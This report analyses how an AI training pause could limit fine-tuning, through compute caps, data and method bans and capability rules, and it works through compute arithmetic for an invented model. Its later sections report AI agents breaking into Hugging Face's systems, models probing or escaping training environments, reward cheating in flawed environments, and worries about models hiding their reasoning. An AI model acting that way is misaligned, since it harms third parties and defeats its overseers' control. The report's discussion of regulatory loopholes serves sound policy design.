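# Limits on fine-tuning during an AI pause: compute caps, data and task limits, and capability rules

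## What fine-tuning is and why a pause must set a limit on it

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, to make that assistant refuse dangerous requests, or to make it better at programming. A pause on frontier AI training is a rule or commitment that stops the training of more capable models for a time, while existing models stay in use. This definition doesn't settle whether fine-tuning is allowed, because fine-tuning starts from an existing model but can make it more capable. Drafters of a pause must therefore decide how much fine-tuning to permit, and what kinds.

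*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed international agreements on AI. Only two of them regulate fine-tuning, and only one of those puts a number on the computation allowed. That limit is 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications used to measure training compute). It appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The draft uses the field's other name for fine-tuning, "post-training", and applies the term to any training of a model that predates the treaty.

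### Three stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities.

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most compute. The weights begin as random numbers. The training program feeds in a passage of text and, at each position, compares the model's predicted probabilities for the next token with the token that follows. It works out which small change to each weight would have made that token more likely, then shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, but it may still respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common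 on the web.

Supervised fine-tuning repeats the procedure on different data. People, or another model, write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains to predict those responses token by token. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as learning from expert demonstrations and reinforcement learning as learning from the model's own output.

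In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, usually several times, and each attempt is called a rollout. A test suite, an answer key or some other judge scores the rollouts, and the weight update makes the steps in high-scoring ones more likely. Where no program can check the result, as with tact or helpfulness, developers use human feedback. In the process that *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, people say which responses they prefer, the developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, and that model scores the rollouts. Both methods need a way to recognise a right answer, but nobody has to write one, so RL can improve a model beyond the examples that people were able to supply.

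Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reproduced all three stages on a small scale, using chess instead of language. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 33,000 puzzles with written-out lines of play, so that the models learned to consider several continuations before choosing a move. They then ran RL on about 62,000 puzzles, with eight attempts at each and a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution. In every run, RL raised the share of puzzles that the models solved in a single attempt. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that the models had almost never produced before, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

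In experiments with chess models, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly constant amount to the score, and that amount was larger for models with more pretraining. If the pattern holds at the frontier, the models in use when a pause begins would gain the most from further RL, and a pause that stopped only pretraining would leave developers free to pursue those gains. That is far from certain, because the chess models are tiny by commercial standards and the only check outside chess used a single language model of 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematics.

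Papers often use "base model" for a model fresh from pretraining. From here on, this report uses it for the model as it stood when the pause began, because that is the useful baseline under a pause. That model will normally have gone through all three stages already.

### Why not freeze everything

The simplest rule would forbid any change to the weights. Nobody would need to argue about what a training run was for, and an inspector could compare the weights in use with a sealed copy. This may well be the right rule for a pause of a few weeks, but Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt that could last decades, and the drawbacks of a freeze would grow over that time.

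The need to fix faults and prevent misuse is the strongest case for an exception. Users keep finding new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) for as long as a model is in service. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the company's preparations for releasing its Astra model, reports that new training techniques helped Astra refuse 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's own tests, and they compare two different models, so the gap does not show how much the refusal training contributed. Still, a developer would struggle to protect a model from jailbreaks for years without any such training.

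Speakers of languages that the base model handles badly also have a claim to fine-tuning, since a pause would otherwise lock in their disadvantage. Changed facts, such as a new law or a revised drug dose, are a weaker reason to allow it, because a developer can often put the current text into the prompt. Scher and colleagues explicitly exclude prompting from their definition of training methods because it doesn't change the weights.

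OpenAI has already had to draw lines of this sort. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week stop to RL on its latest models intended for deployment, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The company delayed its largest planned RL run for longer while smaller training runs went ahead, and it gave safety and alignment work first access to its newly secured research environments. A second stop followed in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI meant both stops to give it time to improve containment. Neither had to last long or withstand a developer trying to get around it, so they are weak evidence of how well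 such lines would work in a treaty. They do show that RL, a form of fine-tuning, was the training the company thought most urgent to stop.

Another argument for limiting fine-tuning comes from the reason for letting people keep using existing models. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers a regime that caps training compute but lets existing systems run freely because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If dangerous systems appeared, running them would also need monitoring, down to quite small clusters of chips. Permission to run a model therefore depends on what the model can do, and unlimited fine-tuning could change that after permission was given. The premise that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous is already open to dispute, since OpenAI judged in September 2026 that Astra could, with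 the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are public, but they think it is feasible to stop large modifications.

A pause can limit fine-tuning in three ways. A compute ceiling caps the FLOP used for fine-tuning, either as an absolute number or as a fraction of the base model's training compute. A data-and-task limit allows fine-tuning only on certain data, by certain methods or for certain purposes. A capability rule allows any fine-tuning as long as the resulting model's scores on specified tests do not exceed the base model's by more than a stated margin.

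### Counting the compute

Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula. If N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes, then

training ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP

generating text ≈ 2 × N × D FLOP

The 2 is there because each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token the model processes. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses this count for current systems. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that this triples the computation, from 2 operations to 6, because the backward pass computes two sets of quantities and each takes about as much computation as the forward pass. D counts repeats, so three passes over the same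 data take three times as much computation as one.

N counts only the active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token.

For RL, Shen and colleagues add the two formulas, counting 2ND for generating the rollouts and 6ND for the weight updates, for a total of 8ND. Some methods also run a frozen reference copy of the model over every rollout to stop the new version from drifting too far, which brings the total to 10ND.

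The formula is an approximation that leaves out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. The GPT-3 paper put it at under 10% of compute for the models of its day. Under the fuller formula in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025), attention in a model of conventional proportions adds a fraction of about L / (12 × W), where L is the length of the text in tokens and W is the model's width, the number of values it carries per token from layer to layer. With 20,000 tokens and a width of 12,000, plausible for a model of 200 billion parameters, the addition is about 14%. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, gives a usual range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier and uses 6 as its baseline. Using another value in that range instead of 6 changes an estimate by at most a third.

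Other omissions could matter more to a regulator. The formula covers one run, so it leaves out abandoned trials and the compute used to score rollouts or to generate training data with another model. It also does not account for data quality, so it gives the same result for a billion tokens of well-chosen problems as for a billion tokens of duplicated web pages.

### Model B and its three requests

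In an invented example, a developer spent 10^26 FLOP pretraining Model B, which has 200 billion active parameters. By the formula, that corresponds to about 83 trillion tokens. A pause begins, and the developer asks permission to do three things.

Request 1 is to fix Model B's refusals. Users have found a way to get dangerous instructions out of the model. The developer has 50,000 examples of the right behaviour, each 1,000 tokens long, and wants to train on the full set three times. That is 50,000 × 1,000 × 3 = 150 million tokens. Training on them takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^8) = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP.

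Request 2 adds a language by training the model on 2 billion tokens of text in a single pass, which takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

Request 3 is for RL on 250,000 coding tasks. The model makes 16 rollouts per task, each 20,000 tokens long including the prompt, so the run processes 250,000 × 16 × 20,000 = 80 billion tokens. The weight updates take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^10) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the rollouts takes 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^10) = 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, for a total of 1.28 × 10^23 FLOP.

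Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP under realistic but optimistic assumptions. The last column below applies that rate. It reflects only the amount of arithmetic, since 16 chips might not have enough memory to train a model of this size.

| | Tokens processed | FLOP | Share of Model B's pretraining | Time on 16 H100s |
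|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1: refusal fix | 150 million | 1.8 × 10^20 | 0.00018% | 3 hours |
| Request 2: new language | 2 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.0024% | under 2 days |
| Request 3: RL on coding | 80 billion | 1.28 × 10^23 | 0.128% | 3 months |
| Original pretraining | 83 trillion | 10^26 | 100% | 200 years |

Request 3 uses about 700 times as much compute as Request 1 and is the only one of the three meant to make Model B better at something dangerous as well as useful, since skill at writing code carries over to attacking it. Yet it uses only about a thousandth of the compute the developer used for pretraining. The weight updates alone take just under 10^23 FLOP, but including rollouts brings the total to 1.28 × 10^23, and including a reference copy as well brings it to 1.6 × 10^23. A cap of 10^23 FLOP would therefore allow the run only if nothing but the weight updates counted.

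## A ceiling on fine-tuning compute

Under a compute ceiling, Model B's developer can tell whether each request is allowed before training starts by adding up the run's FLOP and comparing the total with the limit. Scher and colleagues have drafted the most detailed version, which would leave runs below 10^22 FLOP alone. For a larger run, the country would have to send the training code, the data and a FLOP estimate to an international technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing. Besides the 10^23 limit on fine-tuning, the draft would ban training runs of any kind above 10^24. The *Summary* of the treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in May 2026 keeps all three numbers. Another version, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,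 is softer on one point, since it lets a run go ahead if the international body does not reply within 30 days, though the body can extend that deadline.

### Why fix a number in advance

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They limit compute instead because "computational resources are an available proxy". In a post on how it chose the thresholds, MIRI writes that "we can only know the capabilities of an AI after it is trained", and that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. With a FLOP limit, an inspector can refuse a run before it starts instead of waiting for a model to test.

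This works because developers plan compute ahead, choosing the size of the model and the number of tokens, and they have to reserve chips. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note that the drafters of the European Union's AI Act likewise expected developers to know before the end of training whether a model would cross the Act's compute threshold. A numerical limit also leaves less room for argument between governments that distrust each other. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

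The separate limit on fine-tuning deals with models that are already over the general limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them with public weights. If 10^24 were the only limit, anyone with a copy of one of these models could train it further with almost 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning limit reduces that to 10^23.

The timing argument is weaker for fine-tuning than for new models, though, because fine-tuning starts from a base model whose abilities inspectors can measure before the run. They can also test checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) during fine-tuning. A compute cap still lets inspectors stop a run before a more capable model exists for someone to steal, but a large, unexpected jump in ability is presumably less likely when each run is small.

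The 10^23 limit is also less well justified than the 10^24 limit. MIRI set the 10^24 limit a little below the compute of some near-frontier models to leave room for error, and it calls this a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence within the limit using the methods available when the treaty begins. Scher and colleagues make no comparable argument for 10^23 and describe their numbers as best guesses. They want to prevent superintelligence with some margin for safety and can tolerate some improvement in existing models, so their limit isn't necessarily right for a pause meant to hold every model at its present level.

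A small group could also break the fine-tuning limit in secret. Scher and colleagues would not monitor groups of chips equivalent to 16 H100s or fewer. At the speed they assume, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 73 days to reach the fine-tuning limit of 10^23.

### An absolute cap or a fraction of the base model

The same 10^23 FLOP is a much larger addition to some models than to others. The table below compares it with two fractional rules for Model B and for two models with public weights, whose compute Scher and colleagues estimate.

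| Base model | Training compute | 10^23 FLOP as a share | 15% of base | One third of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 2.5% | 6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 2% | 7.5 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Model B | 10^26 | 0.1% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |

The one-third rule comes from European law. The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, and the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025 use compute as part of the test for when this happens. As WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission treats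 using more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier working paper, adds that the Commission expects to update them as the technology changes.

The Commission designed the test to assign legal duties, so it is a precedent only for setting a threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute. A company that exceeds the threshold may continue training. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, it must then document its modification, summarise the data it used and adopt a copyright policy, and it takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties if the original model was classed as a systemic risk. One third would be a very high ceiling for a pause. It would let Model B's developer use 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP on fine-tuning,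 330 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a California bill, SB 1047, that would have set a fixed threshold for a similar purpose, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill would have treated a fine-tuned version of a model above 10^26 FLOP as a new regulated model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. For the smallest models the bill covered, the compute threshold was 30% of the original compute, close to the European fraction.

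Pistillo and Villalobos themselves propose 15%, and they show how they got there. They start from a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its training compute C:

loss ∝ C^(−0.15)

Under this formula, a small amount of extra training lowers the loss too little to distinguish the improvement from noise. The authors assume the loss has a standard deviation of about 1%, so they look for a 2% drop to be about 95% confident that an improvement is real. Solving (1 + f)^(−0.15) = 0.98 for the extra compute f gives 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. They meant this as the point at which a government should start counting fine-tuning towards a reporting threshold, whether the developer used the compute all at once or in stages.

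The same formula provides the best argument for a fractional cap. Adding a third to the compute lowers the loss by about 4.2% whatever the size of the model, so a fractional cap treats small and large developers alike. Adding 10^23 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.4% for DeepSeek-R1 but only 0.015% for Model B, so on this measure an absolute cap is far stricter for large models.

But the formula describes general pretraining, and developers choose fine-tuning data and RL tasks to improve particular skills with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that some fine-tuning methods have produced large gains using 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. If Shen and colleagues' chess results carry over, a fractional rule would also give the largest allowance to the models that gain most from RL. For a pause on frontier models, an absolute cap seems the safer default.

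### Effective compute and company-wide shares

Effective compute adjusts a FLOP count for better training methods by multiplying it by an efficiency factor. If a new method gets the same result as the old one with a third of the compute, the factor is 3, and a run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP counts as 1.5 × 10^23. The run would exceed a cap of 10^23 even though its raw count is half the limit.

AI companies adopted this measure in their early safety frameworks. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's framework of the same year used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. OpenAI's 2025 revision replaced the multiple with a list of occasions for testing, such as the planned release of a new frontier model. In these frameworks, a bad estimate of the efficiency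 factor led to testing too early or too late, but in a treaty it could change whether a run was legal.

The factor is hard to estimate. Pistillo and Villalobos collect figures for distillation, in which a new "student" model learns from the output of an existing "teacher". In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. In other work, the reduction was closer to tenfold. To find the right factor for a particular run, a regulator would have to train a model with the new method and compare it with one trained the old way. Compute would then lose its main advantage, which is that it can be fixed in advance. Effective compute is probably more useful for revising a cap every year or so than for judging single runs.

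*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a different limit that applies to the whole company. Each frontier company would have to spend a minimum share of its compute, for example 70%, on inference (running existing models) for outside customers. Another 25% would go to safety research whose code and results the company must publish, so that it has little to gain by using that compute to get ahead of its competitors. The remaining 5% would be free for capabilities work, including training. The paper also describes a simpler version in which external customers get 100% of the compute, which amounts to a pause.

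With a cap set as a share of compute, auditors would not have to decide where one training run ends and another begins. But requiring 100% of compute to go to other uses would forbid all fine-tuning, so Model B's developer could not even fix its refusals. Allowing 5% for fine-tuning would permit a lot of it. If a company has 100,000 H100s, 5% of them would perform 10^23 FLOP in under six hours at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. In a year they would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Model B's entire pretraining used. The allowance would also grow whenever the company bought more chips.

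This isn't necessarily a fault, since the 70/25/5 split is meant to slow progress and the AI Futures Project would adjust the shares in response to regular capability measurements. But it means only the 100% version is a rule for a pause, and the group regards it as a stopgap. A treaty could combine the ideas by reserving most compute for customers and setting a per-model limit on any remaining fine-tuning.

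### Loopholes and drafting replies

The easiest way around a limit on each run is to do several runs. Scher and colleagues ban "any post-training run" above 10^23 FLOP, but their draft has no clause that adds successive runs together. Model B's developer could split Request 3 into two runs of 125,000 coding tasks, each using 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP with rollouts included. Both runs would need approval, so the inspectors might notice the split. If the developer instead did thirteen runs of about 9.8 × 10^21 FLOP, each would also fall below the approval threshold.

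A running total closes this gap. The limit would apply to all the FLOP that anyone has spent on the model since the pause began, including on earlier versions it descends from. If a developer trained two copies separately and then merged their weights, the merged model would carry both totals. Public weights make this difficult, because thousands of people may fine-tune their own copies, and each copy would need its own record, which its owner would have a strong incentive to lose.

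A limit on the running total would also have to last for the whole pause. Model B's refusal fix takes 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. Repeating it every week for ten years would use 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just inside the limit, but adding three new languages would push the total over. An annual allowance would be more practical for a long pause, but it would let a developer build up a large total over the years.

A rule that covers only weight updates would also leave some compute uncounted. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Rollouts do not change any parameters, and the draft leaves unclear whether they count. In Request 3 they account for a quarter of the FLOP, but a developer could easily raise this share. If it generated 160 rollouts per task instead of 16 and trained only on the best tenth, the weight updates would still take 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP,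 while generation would rise to 3.2 × 10^23. The developer would use more than four times the limit in total but declare only the weight updates, which fall below it.

The EU AI Act addresses part of this. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a recital that counts all computation intended to improve a model before its release, including pretraining, synthetic data generation (the use of AI models to write training data) and fine-tuning. A pause could use similar wording and list rollouts, scoring, discarded attempts and data from other models. Output that the developer would have produced anyway is harder to cover. Model B answers customers, and its developer could keep the good answers and train on them without declaring any extra FLOP for generating them. The developer could also pay another company to generate and grade rollouts.

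For these cases, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or any other data they retain from serving customers. This would be a sensible addition to a compute ceiling, although it limits data rather than compute. The group has no solution for companies that generate a large stockpile of training data before the rule begins, which it counts among the biggest pitfalls of a pause based on compute shares.

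A limit set as a fraction of the base model's compute can compound if each fine-tuned model becomes the base for the next calculation. With a limit of one third, total compute would reach about ten times the original after eight rounds. Fixing the base compute figure on the day the pause begins would prevent this. Adding an absolute maximum, such as "1% of the base model's compute or 10^23 FLOP, whichever is lower", would also stop the allowance from growing with the size of the model.

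Many developers don't publish their training compute, so an outside company or a regulator may not know what a third of it is. The Commission's guidelines set a default for this situation. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that a company that can't find out or estimate the original compute should use a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models. For Model B, the default would be 3.3 × 10^24, a tenth of the true figure. A low default is the right choice for a pause too, because it gives a developer who wants a larger allowance a reason to disclose the real number and prove it. A high default would give developers a reason not to disclose it. An absolute cap avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the original compute.

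The compute total also depends on how a rule treats number formats. Chips can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and operations on shorter numbers are faster but less precise. A rule that converted everything into 16-bit operations would count an 8-bit operation as half, so a developer could do twice as many. A rule that counted every operation as one would let developers do as many 32-bit operations as 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues calculate both totals and use the higher. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, as it is in their measure of chip capacity, a run of 8 × 10^22 operations counts as 8 × 10^22 in 8-bit format and as 1.6 × 10^23 in 32-bit format. Using low precision therefore can't bring the total below the actual number of operations, which seems to close this loophole.

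Algorithmic progress is the most serious long-term problem for any fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold each year. If that rate applied to fine-tuning and continued through a pause, 10^23 FLOP after five years would achieve as much as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, which is 243 times as much compute and about a quarter of what Model B's pretraining used. MIRI thinks the recent trend has been much faster than threefold. Progress can also come in jumps. The same source estimates that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

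Scher and colleagues would respond by restricting research on better training methods and allowing only approved methods in runs above 10^22 FLOP. Their international body could test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits still worked. Its director could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change beyond thirty days. These measures could slow the problem considerably, but the cap would then depend on a research ban that is much harder to enforce than the cap itself.

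Lowering the cap threefold each year would keep pace with the estimated trend and bring the cap to 4 × 10^20 FLOP after five years. If developers could use the improved methods, their permitted work would also take less compute, so little would change for them. If the pause barred those methods, Model B's developer could no longer add a language, which takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, while a developer who cheated by using them would lose nothing.

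Distillation may not count as fine-tuning under the draft. The 10^23 limit covers training "performed on" a model that predates the treaty. A new student model trained on Model B's output starts from random weights, so the pretraining limit, which is ten times higher, seems to apply instead. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating a student model whenever its teacher was above the threshold. The equivalent in a pause would be to count a student as a version of its teacher and give it the lower limit.

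### Model B's three requests under a ceiling

The table applies the draft's 10^23 limit to Model B under two ways of counting compute. It also applies the European fraction as if it were a ceiling.

| | 10^23 cap, weight updates only | 10^23 cap, rollouts included | One third of base (3.3 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1: refusal fix | Yes, no approval needed | Yes, no approval needed | Yes |
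| Request 2: new language | Yes, no approval needed | Yes, no approval needed | Yes |
| Request 3: RL on coding | Yes, if both inspectors approve (9.6 × 10^22) | No (1.28 × 10^23) | Yes |

With rollouts included, the cap allows the two modest requests and blocks the coding run, which is the result most supporters of a pause would want. But the margin is thin. If the developer cut the number of coding tasks from 250,000 to 195,000, the total would fall to 9.98 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within the limit. Model B would then get 78% of the planned training and very likely most of the benefit, since in the chess experiments each tenfold increase in RL compute added roughly the same amount to the score.

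A lower cap, between 2.4 × 10^21 and about 10^22 FLOP, would stop the smaller version as well. It would still allow the new language but cut the coding run to less than a tenth of its planned size. But these thresholds work only because the invented coding run happens to be the largest of the three. Adding fifty languages at 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP each would take 1.2 × 10^23, nearly as much as the coding run, and no ceiling could then allow the languages while stopping the coding run.

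Under the draft, either of the two inspectors may withhold approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues name two grounds for refusal, inadequate access to the training data and the use of methods not on the approved list. Neither ground would help an inspector choose between the fifty-language run and the coding run.

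## Limits on data, methods and tasks

A data-and-task limit can treat the fifty-language run differently from the coding run, because it depends on what the developer trains on, how, and for what purpose. Under such a limit, Model B's developer could add as many languages as it liked but could not train on coding tasks, however small the run.

Compute is a poor stand-in for danger in fine-tuning, where the same number of FLOP can teach a model Swahili or teach it to write exploits. A rule about tasks addresses the danger more directly and holds up better as algorithms improve. If a new method cut the compute needed for a coding run to a tenth, the run would fall under a FLOP cap, but a ban on coding runs would still stop it. Scher and colleagues mention a precedent from biology, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). It produced voluntary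 guidelines that prohibited especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. A pause could likewise prohibit specific dangerous kinds of training.

Such a limit can take four forms:

- A list of allowed purposes names the reasons for which a developer may fine-tune, such as repairing refusals, translation or medical use.
- A list of allowed methods names the training techniques that a developer may use.
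- A ban on a data source forbids training on data of a certain origin, such as text bought from a company that generated it with AI.
- A ban on a training environment forbids certain settings for RL. An environment consists of the tasks, the tools the model may use on them and the program that scores its attempts.

Any of these bans could block Request 3, since its purpose is coding, its method is RL, its data are the model's own rollouts and its environment lets the model run code. One ban would be enough, but the choice affects what else the rule blocks. A ban on RL, for instance, would also stop developers from using RL with human feedback to make a model more tactful.

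### Approved methods and exempt uses

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a list of allowed methods, the AI Technique Whitelist. The treaty's technical body would maintain the list, and inspectors would check the code of every training run above 10^22 FLOP against it. The list is mainly for catching secret progress in algorithms. The draft restricts research into better training methods, so an unfamiliar technique in a developer's code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

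That has little to do with what a run teaches the model. The draft does not specify which techniques would be on the list, but ordinary RL probably would be, because developers used it widely in 2025. In that case, the whitelist would not stop Request 3. For runs below 10^22 FLOP, nobody would check the method.

A run's purpose matters under two other provisions. One lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director deems safe, although the United States or China could veto an exemption. An exempt run could exceed the general limit of 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The provision doesn't mention the separate 10^23 limit on fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the fifty-language run could qualify. The provision also lists safety evaluations but not safety training, so exempting a large run to fix a model's refusals would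 depend on the director's judgement.

The other provision permits and encourages research on particular applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics, if the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". This condition depends on the work's effect, whatever its purpose. To apply it before a training run, an inspector would have to predict the model's abilities, and Scher and colleagues use compute limits to avoid the need for such predictions. The draft also gives "scientific discovery" as an example of a specific application. A model trained for scientific discovery would presumably practise reading papers, writing analysis code and planning experiments, which together come close to general ability.

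### Barred data sources

The AI Futures Project arrived at its two data bans, on buying AI-generated data and on training on customer data, by asking how a company could abuse a rule that reserves most of its compute for outside customers. Serving customers and producing training data both involve generating text, so a company could produce training data under the guise of serving customers.

For example, a contractor could rent Model B as an ordinary customer, have it attempt the 250,000 coding tasks 16 times each, run the tests and sell the best solution to each task back to the developer. All the generation would count as customer service. The developer would then only need to do supervised fine-tuning on 250,000 solutions of 20,000 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens. That takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^9) = 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which Scher and colleagues would require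 approval. A ban on RL wouldn't cover this either, because the developer never runs an RL algorithm, even though the two steps together are a crude version of RL in which another company does the scoring.

A ban on buying AI-generated data would not cover a dataset of model-written solutions that someone posts for free. During a pause, it would be safer to forbid training on any model's scored output in the barred subjects, regardless of who generated it or whether anyone paid for it. The ban would also need to cover output generated before the pause, or developers would stockpile it.

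The ban on customer data has a drawback that matters for Request 1. When users find a jailbreak, the best record of it is in their conversations, and the developer couldn't train on those. It could still read them and write its own examples of the same trick, but that would be slower and might miss some variants. An exception that lets the developer train on conversations that show misuse, but only to teach refusals, seems worth the extra complexity.

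### Lines that OpenAI and Anthropic drew in 2026

AI companies have already limited their own training by type of work, but their main aim was to keep models from escaping or misbehaving during training, not to stop capabilities from advancing.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued during the two-week stop to reinforcement learning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by the business blog SmarterX, "We still expect to ship great new models soon; this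 impacts further-out releases."

OpenAI restarted its large RL run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. In a post on 1 September, it said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so by then a run's size clearly did not determine whether it could go ahead.

The September stop was broader. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in The Verge, describes a halt from 20 September to all training, evaluation and tool-use inference (running a model that can operate other software) on OpenAI's top models. The summary is a weak source, but it fits OpenAI's statement in The Tribune that it resumed internal inference along with RL. OpenAI cited its own security tests as grounds for resuming. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports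 that OpenAI described those tests publicly on 23 October, three weeks after the restart.

OpenAI resumed training under a new limit on environments. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that models can still use browsers, computer-use tools and code environments, but they practise on an "offline world" of stored web pages instead of the live internet. OpenAI plans to keep the limit until better safeguards justify wider access, and it hasn't said what those safeguards would be. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models.

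Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company paused higher-risk RL environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect when a model tries to probe or escape its environment. By the end of August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

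Anthropic had tried a stricter review in April, when it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated each one only after a fix. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

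Anthropic also broke one of its own rules by accident. It tries not to train on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because doing so might teach the model to hide its real reasoning. Misconfigured software did it anyway. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, cites the company's risk report and puts the share at several percent of all runs. A government enforcing a list of banned methods would have to allow for accidental violations at roughly this rate, and it would have trouble telling them from deliberate ones.

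In all these cases, the companies decided for themselves what was too risky, and they didn't always agree. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, a few days before OpenAI announced its August stop, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic's pause on higher-risk environments was probably in effect when it made that statement. According to the LessWrong commentary, neither company fully paused, and both stopped the parts of their pipelines they couldn't trust.

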